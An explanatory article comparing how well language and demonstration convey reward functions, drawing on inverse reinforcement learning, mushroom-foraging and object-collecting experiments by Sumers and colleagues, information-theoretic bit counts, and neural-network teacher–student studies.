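# Teaching by Telling and Teaching by Showing: Which Conveys More About What Is Valuable

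## What is compared when someone tells or shows what is worth doing?

People pass on what they know about good and bad outcomes in two main ways, by telling and by showing. *Telling* covers any teaching in natural language. *Demonstration*, or showing, means performing all or part of the task while the learner watches. Psychologists compare the two to find out which conveys more, and why. Computer scientists study the same question because a machine that acts for someone has to learn that person's goals, and words and demonstrations are the obvious sources.

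A mushroom guide can teach by telling or by showing. A novice needs to know which mushrooms are edible and which are poisonous, and trial and error is a bad way to find out. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, based an experiment on this case, using nine kinds of invented mushroom that combine three colours with three textures. Green adds 2 points, blue subtracts 2 and red has no effect. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1 and a solid surface has no effect. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3, and a striped blue one is worth −3.

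That table of points is a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a value to each object, action or outcome. The guide knows it and the novice doesn't. A *feature* is a property that the value depends on, such as colour or texture. Researchers often assume that the values of features add up, as they do here. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but it may not hold for real mushrooms.

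Suppose the guide and the novice come to a patch with a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a solid blue one. The guide can pick the spotted red one, which is a demonstration. He can say "pick the spotted red one", which is an *instruction* because it names an action to take. Or he can say "blue ones are bad", which is a *description* because it gives the worth of a feature. The description doesn't tell the novice which red mushroom to pick, but it stays useful at every later patch where something blue grows. The guide can also talk about green mushrooms when there are none around, whereas he can only demonstrate with what is there. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) count this as one of the main advantages of words in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, a shorter paper on the same foraging problem.

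Like a demonstration, and unlike a description, an instruction singles out one act in one place and leaves the novice to work out the reason. So when an experiment finds that telling works better than showing, or the reverse, the result may depend on whether the teachers gave instructions or descriptions.

How much the novice learns also depends on how she interprets what the guide says or does. A *literal learner* uses only what the utterance or act directly conveys. If the guide tells her to pick the spotted red mushroom, she picks it, and at a patch without one she chooses at random. A *pragmatic learner* also asks why the guide chose that utterance or act over the alternatives. If he passes over a striped mushroom of the same colour, she concludes that he prefers spots to stripes. If he says "blue ones are bad" when he could have mentioned any feature, she infers that blue probably matters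 a lot. She can learn more from the same lesson this way, but it depends on guessing correctly what the guide was trying to do. If he meant only that she should take this mushroom now, she may mistake his instruction for a general rule.

### Working backwards from behaviour to values

The standard formal treatment of learning from demonstration is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In the inverse version, the program observes an expert's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make this behaviour the best choice. For example, a learner could watch which mushrooms the guide takes and which he leaves, and use this to reconstruct his table of points.

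Many tables can fit the same choice. A guide who takes the spotted red mushroom and leaves the striped red and the solid blue may like spots, or he may be indifferent to spots and dislike both stripes and blue. Both explanations predict the same choice in this patch, but they predict different choices in a patch with a spotted blue mushroom and a solid red one. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) make the same point in *Show or Tell?* with a teacher who collects a pink circle. The learner cannot tell whether the teacher was attracted to the pink, the circle or the combination.

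More observations rule out some reward functions but still leave more than one that fits. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms. Martin, in university lecture slides, gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good and any behaviour optimal. To choose among the remaining candidates, Ng and Russell added tie-breaking rules, such as a preference for reward functions under which the expert's choice beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

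Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, crediting a 1998 paper by Russell, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) specifies exactly what remains unknown in a favourable case, where the observer knows how the environment works and how heavily the expert discounts later rewards, and the expert favours better options without always taking them. The observer still cannot tell whether the reward includes a bonus attached to particular situations. Suppose somebody paid the guide for entering the north meadow and charged him the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when he left. None of his choices could affect the resulting change in his total, so he would forage exactly as before, and no observer could detect the payments from his basket.

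For teaching, the confusion between features is probably the more serious of these ambiguities. The meadow bonus makes no difference as long as the environment stays the same, but a novice who credits the wrong feature can make mistakes at the very next patch. One remedy is to question the expert, for example by offering him pairs of mushrooms and noting which he prefers. Another is to take into account that he is trying to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) distinguishes people who show a task from people who merely do it, and reports that even standard algorithms learn better from the showing.

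### Habits of teaching, and why they settle little

People's choice between telling and showing varies with age and place, so we can't easily infer from it which method works better. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023) reviewed the evidence in *The cultural evolution of teaching*. In industrialised societies, three-year-olds teach mainly by demonstrating, stepping in physically and giving short commands, but by about five they mostly explain in words. In rural Vanuatu, children kept to learning-by-doing and short commands until the age of eight, and verbal explanation became common only from nine. Quechua caregivers in Peru traditionally teach mostly through non-verbal demonstration, but those with more schooling use more verbal instruction.

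Even within one country, how children teach seems to depend on their preschool. *The development of children's teaching varies by cultural input* (2025) reports a study in which 146 children aged three to seven taught a board game to puppets. Children at a traditional preschool in Beijing were less likely to teach verbally than American children or children at a Beijing preschool with Western-style methods. Each Chinese group came from a single preschool, so something other than teaching style could explain the difference between them, but the result fits the wider pattern. Educated adults who prefer to teach with words may just be teaching the way school taught them, so their preference is weak evidence that words work better.

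For a long time, controlled experiments were little help in comparing telling with showing, because most tested one method at a time. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, point to separate lines of work on demonstration, verbal explanation and evaluative feedback, each with its own tasks. We cannot rank demonstration and explanation from good results on different tasks.

### The object-collecting game

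Sumers and several colleagues at Princeton built a computer game in which a teacher can use either telling or showing on the same problem. In the 2023 version, two strangers play online, and the software assigns one to be the teacher and the other the learner. The learner controls an avatar that starts each round in the centre of the screen. Each corner holds a cluster of five objects, each worth +1 or −1. Both players can see each object's colour (blue or pink), shape (square or triangle) and fill (solid or hollow), but only the teacher can see its value.

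The learner gets 30 seconds to study the layout and plan, then 8 seconds to steer the avatar and collect objects while the teacher watches. Both players then see the net score, so three good objects and one bad one yield 2. The teacher then either types messages into a one-way chat window (the language condition) or replays the same level while the learner watches (the demonstration condition). The game lasts ten rounds, each with a new layout.

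The rule behind the values can be as simple as "pink is good" or can combine features, as in one teacher's message about "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Other versions change the values, the rule or the teacher's view. The original 2020 game compared chat with replayed demonstrations. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) then used a words-only version to collect messages for building artificial learners that could use them.

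| | Original game | Words-only game | 2023 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an object | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | +1 or −1 |
| What determines it | Shape gives the sign, colour the amount | Colour gives the sign, shape the amount | A rule over colour, shape and fill |
| What the teacher sees | Values, with or without the learner's view | Values and the learner's view | Values, with or without the features |
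| Means of teaching | Chat or replay | Chat | Chat or replay |
| Pairs analysed or completing all rounds | 164 | 104 | 208 and 284, in two experiments |

What counts as learning depends on the range of values. When every object is worth +1 or −1, the learner only has to sort good from bad. In the games that used a scale from −10 to 10, she also had to know how good each object was, because she had time to visit only one of four corners and had to pick the best. Teachers also differ in what they can see. A teacher who sees only the values knows that an object is worth 8, but not that it looks like a pink circle to the learner. *Shared perception* is the degree to which the two see the same features.

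### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

To compare telling with showing, the task has to be the same for both. In the 2023 game, the researchers fixed the value at every location for all participants and varied only which shapes and colours went with those values, so every pair faced the same ten maps with the same best routes. The teachers also have to know the same things, which is easy to arrange by giving both groups the same screen.

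Incentives need more care, because a demonstrator has two possible aims, playing well and teaching well. To address this in the original game, Sumers and colleagues paid teacher and learner the same bonus, up to a dollar, based only on the learner's score. The demonstrator's own score was visible but didn't affect the bonus, so he could pick up a worthless object to make a point without losing money.

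Time is difficult to equalise. In that same game, chat teachers could write as many messages as they liked and take as long as they liked, while demonstrators had the usual 8 seconds. Both groups had the same number of turns, one after each round. A sceptic can fairly say that open-ended chat favours words, but it is hard to say what would be fairer, since there is no agreed way to equate a typed sentence with eight seconds of movement.

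Learners also see their score after every round and can learn from it without a teacher, as Sumers and colleagues acknowledge about the words-only game. The original game included 55 solo players who saw only the shapes and colours, and another 56 who saw the values directly. Their scores show how well people do without teaching and with perfect knowledge, respectively. Without the first group for comparison, a method that taught nothing could appear to teach something.

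### Three ways to measure success

The learner's score is the most obvious measure, and the players care about it because it sets their bonus. But it mixes several things. A rough rule that covers most objects can earn a good score, and a teacher might deliberately teach such a rule. A total over ten rounds also depends on how quickly the learner learns, so two learners who end up with the same knowledge can have very different totals if one learned it sooner.

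Testing learners directly on the rule avoids having to infer their beliefs from their choices. At the end of the 2023 game, Sumers and colleagues asked each learner for the value of all eight possible objects, allowing "don't know" as an answer. The number of correct answers measures *transmission fidelity*, how closely the learner's final knowledge matches the rule the teacher was trying to convey. Someone who guessed throughout would get about four right, so a score of five or six is only one or two above chance. For the original game, the researchers estimated learners' beliefs from the corners and objects they chose in the last three rounds. This method is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning and has the same ambiguity, so the researchers had to assume that people rely on only a few features.

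The remaining measure is behaviour in new situations. The game score captures some of this because every round has a new layout, although the same kinds of object recur. Sumers and colleagues also used stricter tests. They ran their artificial learners on 100 separate test levels after each message the learners received, and in the foraging study they calculated how a novice would do on average across all 84 possible patches of three mushrooms drawn from nine kinds. The results can differ widely from an immediate score. A literal novice who has heard only "pick the spotted red one" makes the best choice at the guide's patch, but only 28 of the 84 patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and some of those also contain a better one.

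## How much does one sentence or one demonstration rule out?

We can compare a sentence with a demonstration by counting how many reward functions a learner could believe in before the lesson and how many still fit after it. A lesson that halves the number conveys one *bit*, and a lesson that leaves a quarter of the candidates conveys two. In general, a lesson that cuts N candidates down to n conveys log₂(N/n) bits. This measure ignores how hard a sentence is to compose and how hard a demonstration is to follow, and it assumes that the learner makes no mistakes.

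### Eight types of object

The 2023 object-collecting game has eight types of object, made by combining two colours, two shapes and two fills. Each type is either good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and identifying one takes 8 bits. Suppose the true rule is that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good, whether they are squares or triangles. Then four of the eight types are good.

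A demonstrator who collects only a filled pink square and a filled pink triangle shows that these two types are good. Each of the other six types could still be good or bad, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules, so he has conveyed 2 bits. The 64 include "all pink objects are good" and "all filled objects are good". A learner who settled on either of these rules would be wrong about four of the eight types, which is no better than guessing. If the demonstrator instead collects all four good types, he conveys 4 bits and leaves 16 rules, including the rule that everything is good.

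If the learner takes the sentence "filled pink and hollow blue are good" as complete, only one rule remains, so the sentence conveys all 8 bits. Taken literally, it covers only the four good types, which conveys 4 bits and leaves the same 16 rules as the full demonstration. The other 4 bits come from the learner's assumption that the teacher would have mentioned any other good type.

She can reason in the same way about a demonstration. If the demonstrator steers around a filled blue square in his path, it is probably bad. But he can only show her the value of objects that are nearby. With five objects to a corner, a demonstrator who stays in one can settle at most five types, which leaves 8 rules. The corner with the most points can be the least informative. On one map from their second experiment, Sumers and colleagues found that demonstrators overwhelmingly went to a corner where all five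 objects were good. That corner could settle at most the four good types, because it had no bad objects to avoid.

So far every rule has counted equally, but people find some rules more plausible than others. All 256 are *Boolean concepts*, categories defined by combining yes-or-no features with "and", "or" and "not". A concept's complexity is the number of feature words in its shortest definition. "Pink" has one, while the true rule, "filled and pink, or hollow and blue", has four. Suppose, for illustration, that the learner considers a rule half as likely for each extra feature word. After seeing only filled pink objects collected, she finds "all pink" eight times as likely as the true rule. Even after seeing all four good types, and knowing that some objects must be bad, she finds "anything filled or blue" four times as likely as the true rule.

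The same habit helps when the true rule is simple. If pink is good and the demonstrator collects all four pink types, 16 rules still remain. Apart from "everything is good", the simplest of them is "pink", so the learner reaches the right answer despite the 4 bits of uncertainty that remain. If so, demonstration should nearly match language for simple rules and fall behind for complicated ones. Sumers and colleagues did find that learners taught by demonstration tended to infer simpler rules than the true one.

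### Points on a scale

The mushroom guide has more to convey, because his features are worth different amounts. His reward function is usually written R = w·φ, where φ lists which of the six features a mushroom has, w lists the weights (what each feature is worth), and the dot means "multiply each pair and add up". A spotted red mushroom is worth 0 for red plus 1 for spots. If each of the six weights is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sets of weights, and finding the right one takes 13.9 bits.

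If the guide tells the novice that blue is worth −2, he singles out one of five possible values for that weight and conveys log₂(5) = 2.32 bits. If he picks one mushroom from a patch of three, he can convey at most log₂(3) = 1.58 bits, because he has only three options. His choice gives the novice only inequalities. When he takes the spotted red mushroom and leaves the striped red and the solid blue, she learns that spots are worth at least as much as stripes, and that red plus spots is worth at least as much as blue plus solid. Of the 15,625 tables, 6,210 satisfy both conditions, so this pick conveys 1.33 bits.

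The description conveys more than the pick because it gives an exact number. People usually say something vaguer, like "blue ones are bad". If that means −1 or −2, it leaves 6,250 tables and conveys 1.32 bits, almost exactly as much as the pick. The vague description's only advantage is in which tables it eliminates. It tells the novice the sign of one weight, whereas the pick's inequality over red, spots, blue and solid restricts four weights at once without settling any of them.

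Six exact descriptions, one for each feature, together determine every value in the table. No number of picks can do this, because different tables can lead to the same choices. For example, adding 1 to the worth of spots, stripes and solid gives every mushroom one more point, since each has exactly one texture. Like the meadow bonus, this changes none of the guide's choices.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat this problem in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by grouping together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data from a given source, such as demonstrations. Whether the learner needs to know which function in a group is the right one depends on what she wants to do. If a novice has to take one mushroom from each patch, she can rate every mushroom one point too high and still pick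 the best one. But if she is free to take none, she also needs to know whether the best one is worth eating.

The instruction "Pick the spotted red one", spoken at the same patch, rules out no more than picking the mushroom does. Either way, the same 6,210 tables remain, because the novice learns only that the guide thinks this mushroom is the best of the three. The number of bits conveyed depends much more on whether the guide singles out an act or a feature than on whether he speaks or demonstrates.

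### One equation for words and actions

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a formalism that covers both channels. They treat anything a person does to guide a learner as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as choosing. To use the formalism, we have to specify the set of options C and a *grounding function* ψ, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. The person then chooses option c with probability

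P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option stands for several possible behaviours, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he almost always takes the best option. The learner runs the equation backwards with Bayes' rule, raising her belief in reward functions that made the observed choice likely and lowering it in the others.

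For a demonstration, the options are the courses of action the teacher could have taken, and each stands for itself. At the guide's patch, the three mushrooms are worth 1, −1 and −2. With β = 1, he takes the spotted red one 84% of the time. With the values swapped, so that stripes were worth 1 and spots −1, he would take it only 11% of the time. Seeing him pick it once therefore multiplies the odds of the true table over the swapped one by about seven. Unlike the counting above, this makes the swapped table less likely without ruling it out, because the guide may have made a mistake.

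For an instruction, the options are the things he could have told the novice to pick. The equation treats "Pick the spotted red one" as the act of picking it, so it gives the same 84% and 11%, and the novice learns exactly what the demonstration would have taught her.

Looser wording permits a range of behaviours. "Leave the blue one" permits taking either red mushroom, and their average worth is 0, so a guide who wanted the spotted one taken had a better option. The novice can infer that the guide probably has no strong preference between the two. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that hears "Do not go into the water". It could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have asked for it. The equation makes the learner pragmatic because it always compares what the teacher did with what he could have done.

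It handles descriptions less well because it scores an utterance by the behaviour that results in the present situation. "Blue is worth −2" therefore counts only for steering the novice away from one mushroom. In the foraging study, Sumers and colleagues instead gave descriptions a separate literal meaning, under which the novice discards every table that contradicts the stated weight.

Without a step like that, a sentence can rule out less than a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues illustrate their formalism with a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. A demonstrated route around the rug eliminates reward functions in which the rug is good, and those in which reaching the goal is bad, since the demonstrator could have stopped short of it. "Avoid the rug" gives no evidence about the goal, because in their example every route the sentence could stand for ends at the goal.

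The number of options also limits how much any choice can convey. Someone who picks the better of two routes conveys at most one bit. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) makes this point in arguing that people should give their reasons as well. A sentence is chosen from a much larger set, so it can convey more. In the experiments in *LILO* (2025), which describes a method for finding the outcomes a decision-maker likes best, one message in ordinary language can outperform 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons, though it may take more effort to give.

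### Large and small budgets

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher should choose the smallest set of examples that brings a learner to a target. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that unlimited comparisons narrow the set of possible rewards more than unlimited demonstrations do. Comparisons also narrow it more than corrections, in which the teacher improves on a route the learner took, and emergency stops, in which the teacher halts the learner partway.

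The proof for demonstrations starts from the fact that an expert's route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point. Each of those facts is a comparison between two routes, so a learner who has every possible comparison learns nothing more from demonstrations. Comparisons also rank mediocre routes against each other, which demonstrations never do because the expert takes neither. Some reward functions therefore fit all the demonstrations but put two mediocre routes in the wrong order. The proofs for corrections and stops are similar, because a correction only compares routes with the same start, and a stop only compares the halted beginning of a route with its continuation.

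The theorem assumes a linear reward and a teacher who never errs and can compare any two routes, even from different starting points. It also assumes that at least one comparison doesn't already follow from the demonstrations. Without that last assumption, the proof shows only that comparisons are no worse than demonstrations.

It fails for the mushrooms. A guide who visits every possible patch never has to choose between the two worst kinds, solid blue and striped blue, because the third mushroom in the patch is always better. But he does prefer solid red to striped red, and a mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features, so solid blue must also be better than striped blue. The novice would therefore learn nothing new from comparisons.

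Real teachers can give only a little feedback, and in that case the order reverses. Larian and colleagues tested 1 to 20 pieces of feedback in a small grid world with two features. Demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards at every amount, and comparisons came close only at 15 or more. A demonstration gives an inequality between the expert's action and every alternative at each step of the route, while a comparison gives only one. In simulations with three features, Jeon and colleagues likewise found that it was best to ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

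The particular example a teacher gives can matter as much as the type of example. In a grid with lava, Larian and colleagues found that a learner could learn more from randomly chosen emergency stops than from randomly chosen comparisons between two routes. The stops tended to come just before the lava, but the two routes rarely differed in whether they touched it.

They also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out a wrong reward function, if a second environment has differences between features that never arise in the first. For example, in a wood without green mushrooms, a guide can't show what green is worth by picking, comparing and correcting, though the theorem doesn't cover what the guide could say in words.

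Demonstration has its greatest advantage over telling when the learner needs one fixed answer and no rule. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, consider a learner who has to find a hidden sequence of reasoning steps. They measure feedback by the hypotheses it rules out. With four steps and ten options for each, there are 10,000 possible sequences. If the teacher only tells her whether the whole sequence is right, the difficulty grows with 10,000. If he points out the first wrong step, it grows with 10 × 4 = 40, and if he also corrects that step, it grows with 4. If he shows her the whole sequence, she needs only one lesson, however long the sequence is, because the demonstration is the complete answer and she doesn't have to generalise from it.

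### Choosing a demonstration to be informative

So far the demonstrator has simply done the task well. A good teacher would pick the demonstration that the learner is least likely to misread. To teach even numbers, for example, he would give 2, 18 and 202 rather than 2, 2 and 2. Ho and colleagues build this into a model with three layers. The first is *doing*, in which an expert chooses a course of action j that earns a high reward under the true reward function R. The second is *observing*, in which a learner sees j and infers R from it, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The third is *showing*, in which the teacher chooses j according to what an observer would conclude from it:

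P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

The sum is over every course of action j′ he could take. The larger α is, the more consistently he picks the clearest one.

Suppose a learner in the object-collecting game has narrowed the possible rules to three, which she considers equally likely, and the map has three routes. Route A passes two filled pink objects, route B passes a filled pink one and a hollow blue one, and route C passes a filled pink one and a hollow pink one. Good objects are worth 1 and bad ones −1, and a doer chooses at random among the routes with the highest score.

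| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doer's choice if pink is good | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Doer's choice if filled is good | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doer's choice if filled pink and hollow blue are good | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Observer's belief in the third rule afterwards | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Choice of someone showing the third rule (α = 1) | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 |

If the third rule is true, routes A and B earn the same score, so someone doing the task takes each half the time. Seeing route A lowers the learner's belief in that rule from a third to a quarter, and seeing route B makes the learner certain of it. Someone who is showing the rule therefore takes route B 80% of the time, or 94% if α is 2.

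A learner who knows that the demonstrator is trying to teach can also learn more from route A. He would probably have taken C if he had meant "pink", and B if he had meant the third rule. Her belief in "filled" therefore rises to 71%, compared with 50% for an observer who thought he was only doing the task.

Ho and colleagues tested the model on a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions, or 3 bits. Some participants were paid to do the task and others to show it to a partner. The doers took efficient routes. Those showing the task crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and doubled back, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average against 0.10 for the doers. Their routes were clearer to a partner, and they still earned about as many points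 as the doers.

A clear enough route through that grid could convey all 3 bits, the same as "orange and purple are safe, cyan isn't". The object-collecting game is harder for a demonstrator, who has to convey 8 bits in eight-second turns using only the objects on the map. Most demonstrators in that game don't seem to have looked for the most informative route either. In the second experiment, Sumers and colleagues found that 75% of demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score.

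## Does telling pull ahead as the rule gets more complex?

For the first experiment in their 2023 paper, Sumers and colleagues predicted that language would outperform demonstration as the rule got more complex. They preregistered their sample size and analysis plan. Of the 227 pairs who began the object-collecting game, 208 finished all ten rounds. Each pair kept the same channel and rule throughout.

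### The three kinds of rule

The rules came in three levels of complexity. Each made four of the eight types of object good and the other four bad.

| Level | Example of a rule | Complexity assigned | Right answers out of 8 from the best one-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Pink objects are good | 1 | 8 |
| Intermediate | Filled pink objects and hollow blue objects are good | 4 | 4 |
| High | Filled pink objects and hollow squares are good | 6 | 6 |

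The researchers changed the features from pair to pair, in case people notice colour more readily than shape. One pair might learn that pink was good and another that squares were.

As the last column shows, a learner who believes "pink is good" does no better than guessing under the intermediate rule, but gets six answers right under the hardest one. A fairly good score on the hardest test may therefore mean that a learner has picked up only one feature.

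The figure of 6 is also questionable. It comes from a catalogue of concepts that the psychologist Jacob Feldman published in 2000, and it matches the number of feature words in a definition like "pink but not a hollow triangle, or a hollow blue square". But the definition in the table picks out the same four types with only four feature words. If complexity is measured by the shortest definition, the hardest rule is no more complex than the intermediate one.

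The order of the three levels is probably right, because it has independent support. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared the same kinds of category in 1961, and *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) reports the resulting ranking, in which people find the one-feature rule easiest, the intermediate rule harder, and the third rule hardest. But it isn't safe to assume that the step from 4 to 6 is two thirds as large as the step from 1 to 4.

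### Results of the exit test

Learners' average score rose from about zero (−0.09) in the first round to 3.30 by the tenth. The main measure was how many of the eight types each learner could value correctly at the end. Sumers and colleagues analysed these answers with a logistic regression, which works in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Someone with five right and three wrong has odds of 5 to 3.

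The coefficient for channel was 0.38 (p < .0001). The researchers coded language as 1 and demonstration as −1, so the gap between the channels is twice that, and at average complexity the odds of a right answer were e^0.76, or 2.1, times as high with language. Learners in both groups did worse as the rules got more complex (coefficient −0.29, p < .0001). The interaction between channel and complexity was 0.11 (p < .001), so each extra unit of complexity cut the odds of a right answer by about a third for demonstration and about a sixth for language.

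Together, the three coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer with language were 1.2 times those with demonstration for the simplest rule, 2.3 times for the intermediate one and 3.6 times for the hardest. The difference in the number of correct answers depends on how well the demonstration learners did. If they got five out of eight at every level, language learners would get about 5.3, 6.3 and 6.8. If they got seven on the simplest rule, which is more realistic for something as easy as "pink is good", language would add only about a tenth of an answer.

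These figures assume that each unit of complexity has the same negative effect, so the uncertainty about the hardest rule applies to them too. The direction of the result is more certain, and the scores in the game followed a similar pattern. Complexity also made telling less effective, but the loss was much smaller than for showing.

### Simpler rules than the true one

A wrong answer could come from a random slip or from a coherent but mistaken rule. To tell these apart, the researchers treated each learner's answers as a rule, worked out its complexity and compared it with the true rule's.

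Demonstration learners ended up with simpler rules than language learners, but the effect was weak. The coefficient was 0.24, a difference of about half a feature word between the two groups, and the p-value was .045, just under the usual threshold of .05. The evidence that demonstration learners knew less is much stronger than the evidence that their rules were simpler.

Guessing could also produce part of this effect. The average complexity across all 256 possible sets of answers is between 4 and 5, so someone who guessed throughout the hardest condition would seem, on average, to have simplified its rule, which has a complexity of 6. Guessing would not, on average, look like simplification of the intermediate rules, which have a complexity of 4, so the finding that demonstration learners simplified those too helps the researchers' case.

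### Did the teachers simplify on purpose?

Sumers and colleagues raise another explanation, that teachers may have deliberately taught rough rules that would score well. At least one teacher in the experiment did teach a simplified version first. Under the intermediate rule, "take the filled pink ones" is an attractive shortcut because it never leads the learner to a bad object. If she assumes that everything else is bad, she gets six answers out of eight right, wrongly rejecting only the hollow blue objects.

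A chat teacher can take this shortcut as easily as a demonstrator can, so the shortcut would explain the gap only if demonstrators took it more often. That is doubtful, since most demonstrations in the second experiment earned the highest score. It seems more likely that the learners did most of the simplifying.

Teachers who work with examples sometimes simplify, but this need not distort the lesson. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked people to teach patterns by making necklaces that contained them. The teachers kept the right patterns but made simpler necklaces than a program that chose at random among all the necklaces with those patterns. A simple necklace has fewer alternative interpretations, and a second experiment found that this simplicity helped. A demonstrator in the object-collecting game has less room to simplify,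 because he has to work with whatever is on the map.

Memory and attention may also limit how well people learn complicated rules. The researchers reply that these factors, like the temptation to simplify, were the same in both conditions, so the difference in results must come from the channel, at least for the teacher and learner taken as a pair. That is a good answer to the objection that one group just had better memories, but it doesn't show that the two channels make equal demands on memory. A learner who reads "filled pink and hollow blue" has one phrase to remember, while a learner who watches a demonstration has to keep track of which objects the avatar took and passed over, and compare them across rounds. Part of the advantage of language may be that it leaves less to remember. This matters for a theory of why language works, but hardly matters to someone choosing how to teach,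 since the learner ends up knowing more from language whatever the reason.

### Teachers and learners with no language to begin with

The chat teachers also had the advantage of already sharing a language, English, with their learners. Most of them used words like "filled" and "pink", and in the second experiment the result changed when teachers couldn't see these features. The first experiment doesn't test whether language would still do better if teachers and learners had to build their vocabulary from nothing.

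Human participants for that test would be hard to find. Yu, Goodman and Mu used pairs of small neural networks instead in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023). In each pair, the teacher receives a table of points for colours and shapes and sends a message. The student receives the message and three objects, and has to choose the most valuable one. The teacher doesn't know which three objects the student will face, so the message has to be useful for any set. Researchers call this task *signalling bandits*, after the "bandit" problems in which a player chooses between options with unknown payoffs.

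As with the mushrooms, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Colour values range from −6 to 6 and shape values from −3 to 3. The easiest version has three colours and three shapes, which makes nine objects and 84 possible sets of three, the same numbers as in the foraging task.

The two kinds of message work as follows:

- In the language condition, the teacher network sends a string of symbols from a vocabulary of 80. The symbols mean nothing at first and acquire a use only through training.
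- In the demonstration condition, the teacher network selects one or more sets of three objects and marks the best object in each.

The researchers trained each pair together on 128,000 games, adjusting both networks to raise the points they earned. They used 80% of the possible tables for training and the rest for testing. A score of 0 means the student network did no better than chance, and 1 means it always found the best object.

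Yu and colleagues first varied the length of the messages, with four colours and four shapes. Language improved up to about ten symbols and then levelled off. Demonstration levelled off after only two examples when the teacher network selected them. Randomly chosen examples gave worse results, which kept improving as more examples were added. Language did about as well as selected demonstrations when messages were short, and better when they were long.

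The number of possible messages can't explain this, because there are more than 100 billion combinations of five demonstrations but only about 3 billion strings of five symbols.

### From three values per feature to six

For the main comparison, the researchers fixed messages at ten symbols or two demonstrations and made the task harder by adding colours and shapes.

| Values per feature | Kinds of object | Possible sets of three | Possible tables of points | Bits needed to identify the table |
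|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 84 | 36 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 560 | 576 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 2,300 | 14,400 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 36 | 7,140 | 518,400 | 19.0 |

On tables the networks had not seen, demonstration worked better than language with three values per feature, but language worked better with more. Language performed similarly at four and five values and slightly worse at six, while demonstration got worse as the task grew.

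The bit counts suggest why. Two picks from sets of three convey at most 3.2 bits if the student takes them literally, however many colours and shapes there are. The choice of which sets to show can convey more, but the student has to learn how to interpret it. A student can also do well without identifying the whole table, so the last column overstates how much information the student needs. Yu and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the number of possible demonstrations grows rapidly as values are added, whereas the number of simple generalisations, such as "red is good", grows slowly. There are six colours and shapes to comment on in the easiest version and only twelve in the hardest.

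Demonstration's advantage in the easiest version calls for more caution, because language did about as well on the tables used in training and fell behind only on new ones. The networks trained on about 29 of the 36 tables, few enough that a pair using language could settle on symbols that worked for those tables but not for others. Demonstrations were less prone to this problem, probably because the student network processed the demonstrated objects with the same component it used for the objects it had to choose from. This tied demonstrations, unlike symbols, to the task from the start.

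Two people who both speak English don't have that difficulty. Yu and colleagues predict that demonstration may be better for very simple tasks when there are no established conventions. In the human experiment, participants did at least as well with language as with demonstration, even on the simplest rule, but this doesn't contradict the prediction because they already had conventions.

### When the teacher knows less

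The researchers also imitated a less competent teacher by cutting the share of tables used in training to as little as 5%. Performance with demonstrations declined, dropping sharply when the share reached around 20%, and ended at chance. Performance with language also declined but stayed well above chance.

In one run at the 5% level, the language teacher used only two different messages. Two messages can convey at most one bit, so this teacher can't have been passing on exact values. Of two messages examined from a better-trained teacher, one tended to go with tables in which red, blue, squares and circles were worth more, and the other with tables that favoured green, squares and pentagons. Such a message gives a rough idea of what tends to be valuable. The poorly trained demonstration teacher used many more different messages, including some on the test that had never appeared in training.

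The two networks trained together, however, so the "less competent teacher" was paired with a student that had also seen fewer tables. The result may reflect the student's inexperience as much as the teacher's lack of knowledge.

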